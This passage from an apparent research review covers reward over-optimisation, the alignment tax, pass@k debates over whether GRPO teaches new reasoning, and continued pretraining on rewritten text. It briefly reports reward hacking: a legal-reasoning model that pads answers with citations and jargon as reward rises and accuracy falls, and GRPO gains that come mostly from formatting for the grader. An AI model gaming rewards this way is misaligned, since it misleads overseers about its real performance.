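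Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall with DPO. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slows over-optimisation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round brings a smaller gain. Bai and colleagues updated their reward model about once a week.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model in legal reasoning with a reward only loosely linked to correct answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 new questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong.

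### The tax in recent models

In recent work, the capability lost to preference training ranges from negligible to large, depending on the model and the data. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train models on comparisons about harmlessness. Average scores on five benchmarks fell by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using only 5% of the pairs, chosen to disturb the model little, cut these losses to 0.9 and 0.1 points. For Llama, a random 5% did almost as well, with a loss of 1.1 points, so most of the reduction came from training on less data. The chosen pairs did teach the preferences better, with Llama favouring the preferred answer in 56% of new pairs, compared with 52% after training on the random sample and 54% after training on the full dataset.

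DPO can also leave other abilities almost unchanged. *RoadMapper* (2026) used it to train Qwen3-32B to plan research. The model's score on MATH-500 fell from 88.4% to 87.8%, a difference of three problems, and its score on a test of basic programming rose from 69.6% to 71.9%.

The largest recent capability losses came from supervised training on refusals. In *Safety Tax* (2025), teaching two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without reasoning first lowered their reasoning accuracy by about 15 points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found larger losses when the safety examples were less like the model's own writing, and rewriting the examples to match it recovered much of the lost accuracy. The losses may therefore come more from how the examples are written than from the goal of making a model safe.

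In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller change to an OpenAI model's training. They replaced 5% of its reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard data.

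| Test | Standard data | With 5% replaced | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are statistically significant, but the results on the other two tests are consistent with a small loss. Refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Both models went through reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the effect of swapping some of the data, not the effect of alignment training compared with none.

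The cause of the capability gains is also unclear. In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. The improvements on alignment and health tests disappeared, which shows that they depended on the reward. But the team did not report this check for science, mathematics or coding, where the conversations themselves could have contributed to the gains.

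### Recalling stored knowledge

The alignment tax might be expected to include lost facts, but some reinforcement learning makes stored facts easier to recall. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared publicly released models on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test about medical codes. The table shows accuracy for four versions of Qwen2.5-32B:

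| Version | Direct answer | Prompted to work through the code hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 50.5% |

The reasoning version led the base model by 26 points when both answered directly, but by only 10 with the structured prompt. Much of the knowledge the base model seemed to lack was therefore already in it. The prompt also cut DeepSeek-R1's lead over the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 from 24 points to 7.5. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the versions also differ in other training.

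In a controlled experiment from the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts it could not recall, then tested it on other facts that were common in web text but that it had also failed to recall. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same training data raised it to only 1.0%. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own latest correct answers raised accuracy to 9.6%, but doing this once with a fixed set of answers raised it to only 2.4%, so most of the gain came from training on fresh attempts by the current model.

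Written reasoning can itself help recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes this partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that lead the model towards the answer, although invented facts along the way make errors more likely. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ruled out this explanation by telling models to answer without reasoning. They also removed test questions about any fact in the training data. These are the results on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, in percent:

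| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 34.1 |

The reward here was for correct answers, not ones people preferred. DPO with fixed pairs added almost nothing. The original models could usually produce the facts that reinforcement learning had made easier to recall when given 256 attempts per question. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% to 5%, no method helped meaningfully.

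## Does reinforcement learning teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before?

In the experiments on factual recall, the original models could usually produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning had mainly made those answers more frequent. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether the same is true of reasoning. Some think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a base model more reliable at what it can already do. Others report trained models that solve problems their base models never solved.

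The answer depends largely on what "could not solve" means. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model could in principle write the solution to any problem. In practice, researchers count a problem as out of reach if the model fails at it in a fixed number of attempts, such as 64, 128 or 256, though the model might solve it if given 10,000.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

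Most experiments in this debate use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the group-based form of RLVR described earlier. It makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. An answer's *advantage* is the direction and strength of this change.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the advantage as

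```
A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + ε)
```

where r_i is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The Olmo 3 version leaves out the division. For a group of eight answers, the formula gives these advantages:

| Correct answers | Average reward | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
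|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a single correct answer in a group of eight, but if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success.

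This is the main theoretical argument that RLVR cannot teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, but it applies only to one problem at a time. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns from problems it sometimes solves could also help with problems it never solved in training. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

### The evidence for sharpening

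In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for sharpening by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), the trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models recovered many of the same successes when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues also checked a sample of the base models' correct answers for valid reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer by luck.

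Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in newer models. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen3 base models, with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand, and tested them on the 120 AIME competition problems from 2022 to 2025. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once, in percent:

| Attempts | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, trained |
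|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

The trained 4B model leads by more than 8 points up to 64 attempts, then loses its lead. Some of the base model's late progress may come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. The 4B base model also had more chances to guess correctly, because it gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at a problem, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Even when the two models solve the same number of problems, they do not necessarily solve the same ones.

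Results also vary widely between models. Cai and colleagues applied ordinary RLVR to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Pass@256 fell by 0.5 points on average, but fell by 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rose by 14 for Qwen3-8B.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Pass@k is an average over problems, and training can raise the success rate on some problems while lowering it on others. Suppose a test has two problems, which a model solves in 50% and 2% of its attempts, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%, because the model now has only a 23% chance of solving the harder problem in 256 attempts.

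Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at individual problems instead of averages. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of the attempts were correct, far too many to be lucky guesses. The base model could therefore already solve these problems before the training. However, GSM8K is an easy test for a model specialised in mathematics, so the experiment had little chance of finding a new ability.

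### Longer training and new combinations of skills

However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. Du and colleagues also found that short runs can miss a real improvement. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct seemed to stop improving, but only because the training schedule had shrunk each update. After 2,000 further steps with updates of constant size, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This is a gain in accuracy but not necessarily in coverage, which they did not measure here.

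In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. According to Qu, they first taught models individual functions, such as f and g, without showing them any examples of the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. Because the researchers controlled what the models had seen, this is stronger evidence of learning than a higher score on a public benchmark.

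Wang and colleagues suggest how such an ability could arise from sharpening alone. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting all five right is

```
0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%
```

If training on single steps raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of a full solution becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A moderate improvement in each step therefore makes a full solution about 70 times as likely.

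Wang and colleagues trained and tested models on four invented systems of rules. In one, the model adds three-letter codes position by position, starting again at A after Z, so that ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to 12B parameters trained only on problems with one operation, then were tested on problems with two to five. Of the problems that the original models had never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

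The models never trained on problems with several operations, so the result shows that RLVR can help with problems it never rewarded, but not that the original models had no chance of solving them. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would have about a 27% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 2,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues call the change a new capability. A supporter of the sharpening view could accept every measurement and call it a large increase in a small probability, but the difference hardly matters to a user who can make only a few attempts.

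### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first

Sharpening might also come from the stage before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained several versions of each copy, including one with GRPO alone and one with SFT followed by GRPO.

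After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When SFT came first, it greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then slightly reduced it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening occurs only after SFT. They suggest that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions has little left to discover during reinforcement learning.

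The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the test stopped at 32 attempts. The Qwen3-4B model trained by Zhang and colleagues was also well ahead of its base model at 32 attempts, and its lead disappeared only between 64 and 256. That model had not gone through separate SFT either, but its pretraining data may have included worked solutions. If so, the experiment was not a clean test of reinforcement learning without supervised examples. Some of Bansal and colleagues' runs on the earliest checkpoints also failed to improve at all, and their main results exclude these runs.

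Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Sampling more answers per problem did not change the final result. A 4B model scored higher than the 1B model both before and after training, but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the 1B model's pretraining produced a much larger gain, which suggests that reinforcement learning depends heavily on earlier training. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning also tended to have a higher pass@k afterwards.

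Training on outside solutions could widen coverage more than training on the model's own attempts. When Bansal and colleagues used all of the roughly 23 worked solutions available for each problem, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning on GSM8K when models had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem. SFT on one solution per problem had no such advantage.

### Agents that search for information

An *agent* is a model that works in several rounds, for example by running a search, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that ordinary pass@k is too limited for agents because it ignores the number of rounds. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", an agent may have to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it can search only once per attempt,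 more attempts don't remove this problem.

They therefore propose *pass@(k,T)*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt is limited to T rounds. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, applied to attempts with that limit. With T = 0, the model has no tools and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 HotpotQA questions, using GRPO for one copy and SFT on correct search records for another. They tested the models on 100 questions of each type. The table shows how many each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds for the search questions:

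| Type of question | Original | After SFT | After GRPO | Gained and lost through GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On dependent searches, the GRPO model scored 33.5% with one attempt, slightly below the original model's 36.3%. It moved ahead at around four attempts and led by 4 points with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern for mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do.

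The evidence for this is weak. Only six of the 100 questions changed status, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the observed five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which was not in the training data, six questions also changed status, three in each direction. The comparison with SFT provides stronger evidence. Nine dependent questions were solvable only after GRPO and one only after SFT, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

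Reinforcement learning may have protected coverage more than it extended it. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model tried an average of 40 different search sequences, the GRPO model 45 and the SFT model only 15. Both the original and the GRPO model gained little after two rounds, so GRPO had not taught longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reweighting, in which the model more often chooses existing strategies that lead to correct answers.

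### Whole solutions and component skills

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems depends on what the model can do beforehand, and proposes two measurements of that prior ability. *Full-solution support* is how readily the model already produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest k that available compute allows. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model carries out each component skill when told which one to use. It is scored by the least reliable skill, since one missing skill can block the whole solution.

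These measurements define three situations, or regimes:

- **Amplification:** The model has the component skills and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning makes these more frequent, so most of the gain appears at a small k.
- **Composition-limited:** The model has the skills but rarely or never combines them correctly. Reinforcement learning can teach the combination if some attempts succeed. Otherwise the model needs help, such as worked examples or rewards for intermediate steps.
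- **Acquisition-limited:** The model lacks some of the skills as well as whole solutions. It first needs other training, such as SFT or mid-training, to supply them.

If a model produces whole solutions but seems to lack the skills, Qu recommends checking the test before drawing conclusions. The model may have used another method or seen the answers.

Qu tested the idea on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu gave the models different amounts of supervised training, followed by identical GRPO. The table shows pass@64 in percent before and after GRPO, with the later figure averaged over three runs:

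| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

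The two Qwen models carried out F and G almost perfectly but never combined them correctly, so GRPO had no successes to reward. A hundred mixed examples led to some successes, and GRPO then increased them considerably. Coverage rose as well as accuracy, which would not be expected from sharpening alone.

Gemma improved even though it had solved none of the test problems before GRPO. According to the training records, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for it to start learning. A model with a pass@64 of zero on a test can therefore still receive rewards in training.

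The experiment gives much stronger evidence that whole solutions matter than that component skills do. Every model that improved had produced at least a few correct solutions beforehand. Models trained on F and 300 mixed sequences also improved, though they scored close to zero when tested on G alone. They could evidently use G within a sequence, so the separate test had missed the skill. Training on G did help when models had only 100 mixed sequences, because only those that had learned both operations then produced any successes. But pass@64 already captures those successes, and Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring component skills improves predictions.

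The three regimes still help to explain why earlier studies disagree. The 29 GSM8K problems were a case of amplification, since the base model already solved them in almost a quarter of its attempts, while the withheld combinations of f and g were a case of composition. Real mathematics problems are harder to classify because there are many ways to divide a solution into steps. The boundary between the regimes also depends on how many attempts a developer can run.

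If a model produces whole solutions too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward them, a few outside examples may be enough to get learning started. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues measured which training problems a model could solve in 256 attempts, chose 20 near or beyond that limit, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them. They then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models, and all five models improved.

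This shows what the combination can do, but the new solutions came from the teacher, not from reinforcement learning. The starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt. A short limit on answer length or a grading problem could explain this, in which case part of the gain might come from answers that fit the limit or are easier to grade.

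### Which choices produce the gain

Zhang and colleagues also investigated which parts of an answer account for the improvement. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version on the same text and sampled each token from the base model unless the two models preferred different next tokens. In those cases, about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's choice.

The table shows the results on the 120 AIME problems, in percent:

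| Method | Solved with one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, using the base model's preferred token where the models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choices where they disagree | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. Every answer written this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing only that word recovered 35% of the gain.

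The figure for "Alright" is approximate because beginning with "Alright, I" raised accuracy to 11.6%, while the unchanged base model scored between 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated tests. The later token choices mattered more, adding 5.2 points beyond the opening word, but they had to be the trained model's choices. Always taking the base model's preferred token at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

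The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write this word after certain formulas, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in 16 attempts, openings and pauses made up less than 3% of the changes, and three quarters were ordinary rewording. Training seems to affect when the model checks its work or changes course, and copying the words does not reproduce that.

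Making the base model's most probable answers more frequent did not reproduce the gain either. Zhang and colleagues used *power sampling*, which approximates raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. RLVR favours correct answers, which are not always the base model's most probable ones.

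These results show that the base model can write almost all of a successful solution if the trained model chooses a small share of the tokens, but not that the base model could have chosen those tokens itself. The program ran the trained model at every position, and the few tokens it took from that model may contain exactly what training had added.

A small share of tokens can also change an entire answer, because each borrowed token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Each successful answer in the sample contained about 240 changes to the text. Answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

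The mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. This suggests that a model can keep most of the accuracy gained through RLVR without losing as much variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result does not show that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model.

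### What changes inside the model

Du and colleagues looked for new abilities in a model's internal numbers. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks these numbers into features people can often interpret, such as the start of a new step. They trained one autoencoder on all the saved versions of the model so that each feature kept the same meaning across versions.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a short run of GRPO mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model while it was writing, without changing its weights. These are the results, in percent:

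| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original, with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After GRPO | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

GRPO more than tripled the score on the measure that training rewarded. But when correct answers in any format were counted, the gain was only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from the model putting its answer where the grader could find it.

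The study also found a set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features made almost no difference. Adding the arithmetic features to the base model raised its accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Reinforcement learning may therefore help a model sustain a calculation it can already begin, an effect that a fixed change to its internal numbers cannot reproduce.

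Worked examples in the prompt brought out some of the same ability. On GSM8K, they raised one base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% that its trained version reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, far below the trained version's 61.4%.

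## What does continued pretraining add?

Reinforcement learning builds on solutions that a model already produces occasionally, so its results depend on earlier training. Continued pretraining changes that starting point by training the model on more text, from 15 million to 500 billion tokens in recent experiments. The extra text can supply facts that the original training data lacked and can prepare the model to gain more from later SFT and reinforcement learning.

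### Why a fact needs many wordings

A model that has read a fact once usually can't use it. Suppose a document says "The Varden Observatory, which opened in 1987, has three telescopes." Training on this sentence makes "1987" more likely after those exact words. A user who asks when the observatory opened gives the model a different context, and the training may not make the date more likely there. Answering which observatory opened in 1987 is even harder for the model, because of the reversal curse. But if the model sees the fact in dozens of wordings, the contexts share little except the observatory and its opening, so linking the date to the observatory itself is probably the easiest way to predict the date in all of them.

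Well-known facts appear on the web in many forms, but a specialist document may state each of its facts only once. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add variety by having a language model rewrite the documents repeatedly, using seven fixed prompts. The prompts are for key concepts, a mind map, implications, difficult questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher-style explanation. Each prompt also includes an instruction to keep strictly to the source.

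In their main test, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote 200 short Wikipedia passages and then trained on the result. It had to answer 974 questions about the passages without seeing them. The table compares several ways of writing the same amount of training text, about 120 million tokens:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Text from SEAL, a generator trained by reinforcement learning | 74.2% |
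| Paraphrases | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% |
| Text from Active Reading, which devises new strategies for each document | 90.3% |
| Text from the seven SPA prompts | 91.3% |

The model scored 91.4% with the passages in its prompt, so training had put nearly everything the questions required into the weights. The model wrote its own training text, so the gain did not come from a stronger teacher.

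The choice of prompts mattered less than having a large amount of varied text. Plain paraphrases produced 93% of SPA's gain, and SPA's lead over Active Reading amounts to about ten questions. SEAL was ahead when each method wrote only a few versions of each passage, but it fell behind with more because its text was repetitive. In a sample of five passages, a compression program shrank SEAL's text to a nineteenth of its size and SPA's to about a quarter. SEAL's generator had learned to write the kind of text that helped most in small amounts, and further samples added little.

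Rewriting on this scale takes a lot of computation. The 120 million tokens are 4,000 times the length of the original passages. SPA had already reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens, so gaining the last 3.6 points took more than five times as much text. Longer documents are also harder to learn. Tang and colleagues used a stronger model to expand 265 texts of about 5,000 tokens each into 455 million tokens. Training on the expanded text raised Llama-3-8B's score on multiple-choice questions about the originals from 39.3% to only 57.0%.

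### Training compared with retrieval

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and use *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieval with continued pretraining and SFT on three 7B models. The test questions, each with four options, were about events in the United States in 2024, after the models' training data ended. They were *multi-hop*, meaning that the answer depends on combining several facts.

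| Model | Original | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining is not enough for multi-hop questions, but they tested a weak version of it. They trained a small LoRA adapter on the original articles for 20 passes without rewriting them, so the model saw the same wording each time. They also report dividing the articles into 1,000-token pieces and then cutting sequences to 300 tokens, so the models may have missed most of the text. Continued pretraining can help with multi-hop questions. Tang and colleagues turned 609 news articles into 15 million tokens of new text, and training on it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on multi-hop questions about the articles from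 60.9% to 86.6%.

The high scores for SFT probably overstate how much models learn from it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short passages, so many test questions may cover the same facts as the training questions. The fine-tuned models also had an added layer trained to choose among the options, while the others had to assign the highest probability to the correct letter.

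Retrieval does not require guessing which questions people will ask, and updating it only requires replacing a document. For a small collection of documents, training on rewritten text can work as well as putting the right passage in the prompt, but only after a model has written thousands of versions of each passage. Tang and colleagues present their method as a complement to retrieval.

### Updating a model with recent text

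A developer who wants to bring a model up to date has far more text than a few hundred articles. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models on educational web pages that a crawler had collected after each model's cutoff date. They then asked the models questions generated from daily news, some about events before the cutoff and some about later ones. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct answers, in points:

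| Model | Original training tokens | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after cutoff | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 2 trillion | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 4.2 trillion | +7.7 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 4.2 trillion | +16.7 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | up to 9 trillion | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
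| Llama-3.2-3B | up to 9 trillion | +3.0 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 trillion | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.1 |

On multiple-choice questions, the models improved more on new events (4.1 points on average) than on old ones (0.5 points), as we would expect if they had mainly learned about recent events. On true/false questions, however, they gained slightly more on old events. Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on old events to overlap between crawls. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses were new, so the training also repeated older material. The models may also have become better at answering true/false questions in general.

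Another of their tests also suggests that only part of the gain was new knowledge. They wrote questions from pages published after the most recent training text. Training still raised the average score on these questions by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main set of post-cutoff questions. The training text could not have included reports of later events, so much of the improvement must come from better background knowledge or better use of the question format.

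The Llama models generally gained least, but the difference varied by question type, and Llama-3.2-3B improved more than any other model on multiple-choice questions about new events. Each result comes from the best of two to nine learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. This makes the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

The models lost little general ability in training. Their average score on 13 standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, and the largest loss was 0.06, on a test of common sense. Their answers to the news questions changed more. Across all the training runs, models lost roughly 0.6 previously correct answers for every new one they gained. Some of these changes are probably noise, because a model that is guessing on a true/false question can switch its answer after any small change to the weights. The repeated web pages also protected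 older knowledge, so training on a narrower set of documents could cause larger losses.

The quality of the text mattered more than the quantity. For two of the three models, six billion tokens of highly rated pages worked as well as 40 billion tokens of more mixed quality. Seven passes over the smaller set helped Gemma no more than one pass did. High-rank LoRA adapters raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on new events from 0.484 to 0.534, close to the 0.540 reached with full training. The gains from continued pretraining remained after SFT. DPO then increased them for OLMo2-7B and slightly reduced them for Llama-3.1-8B.

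### New facts and false answers

In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know made it *hallucinate* more, or state more falsehoods as if they were true. This raised the concern that teaching a model new facts makes it less reliable about those it already knew.

Öncel and colleagues' results support part of this concern, since every model lost some correct answers while learning new ones. But most of the models became more accurate overall, even about older events. Continued pretraining on broad text may therefore be safer than fine-tuning on isolated unknown facts, though no experiment here compared the two directly. True/false and multiple-choice questions also do not measure how often a model invents answers to open-ended questions.

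Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied how models apply new facts to cases they were not taught. They took relations a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then taught the model many examples, such as that the label for Paris is "crab", and asked for the label for Munich. A model can get this right only by using what it had already learned about where Munich is.

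Success depended more on whether a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, could read the original facts from the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning than on the model's ability to recall them, which was not enough by itself. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy and the model's success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how many examples it saw and other differences between the relations.

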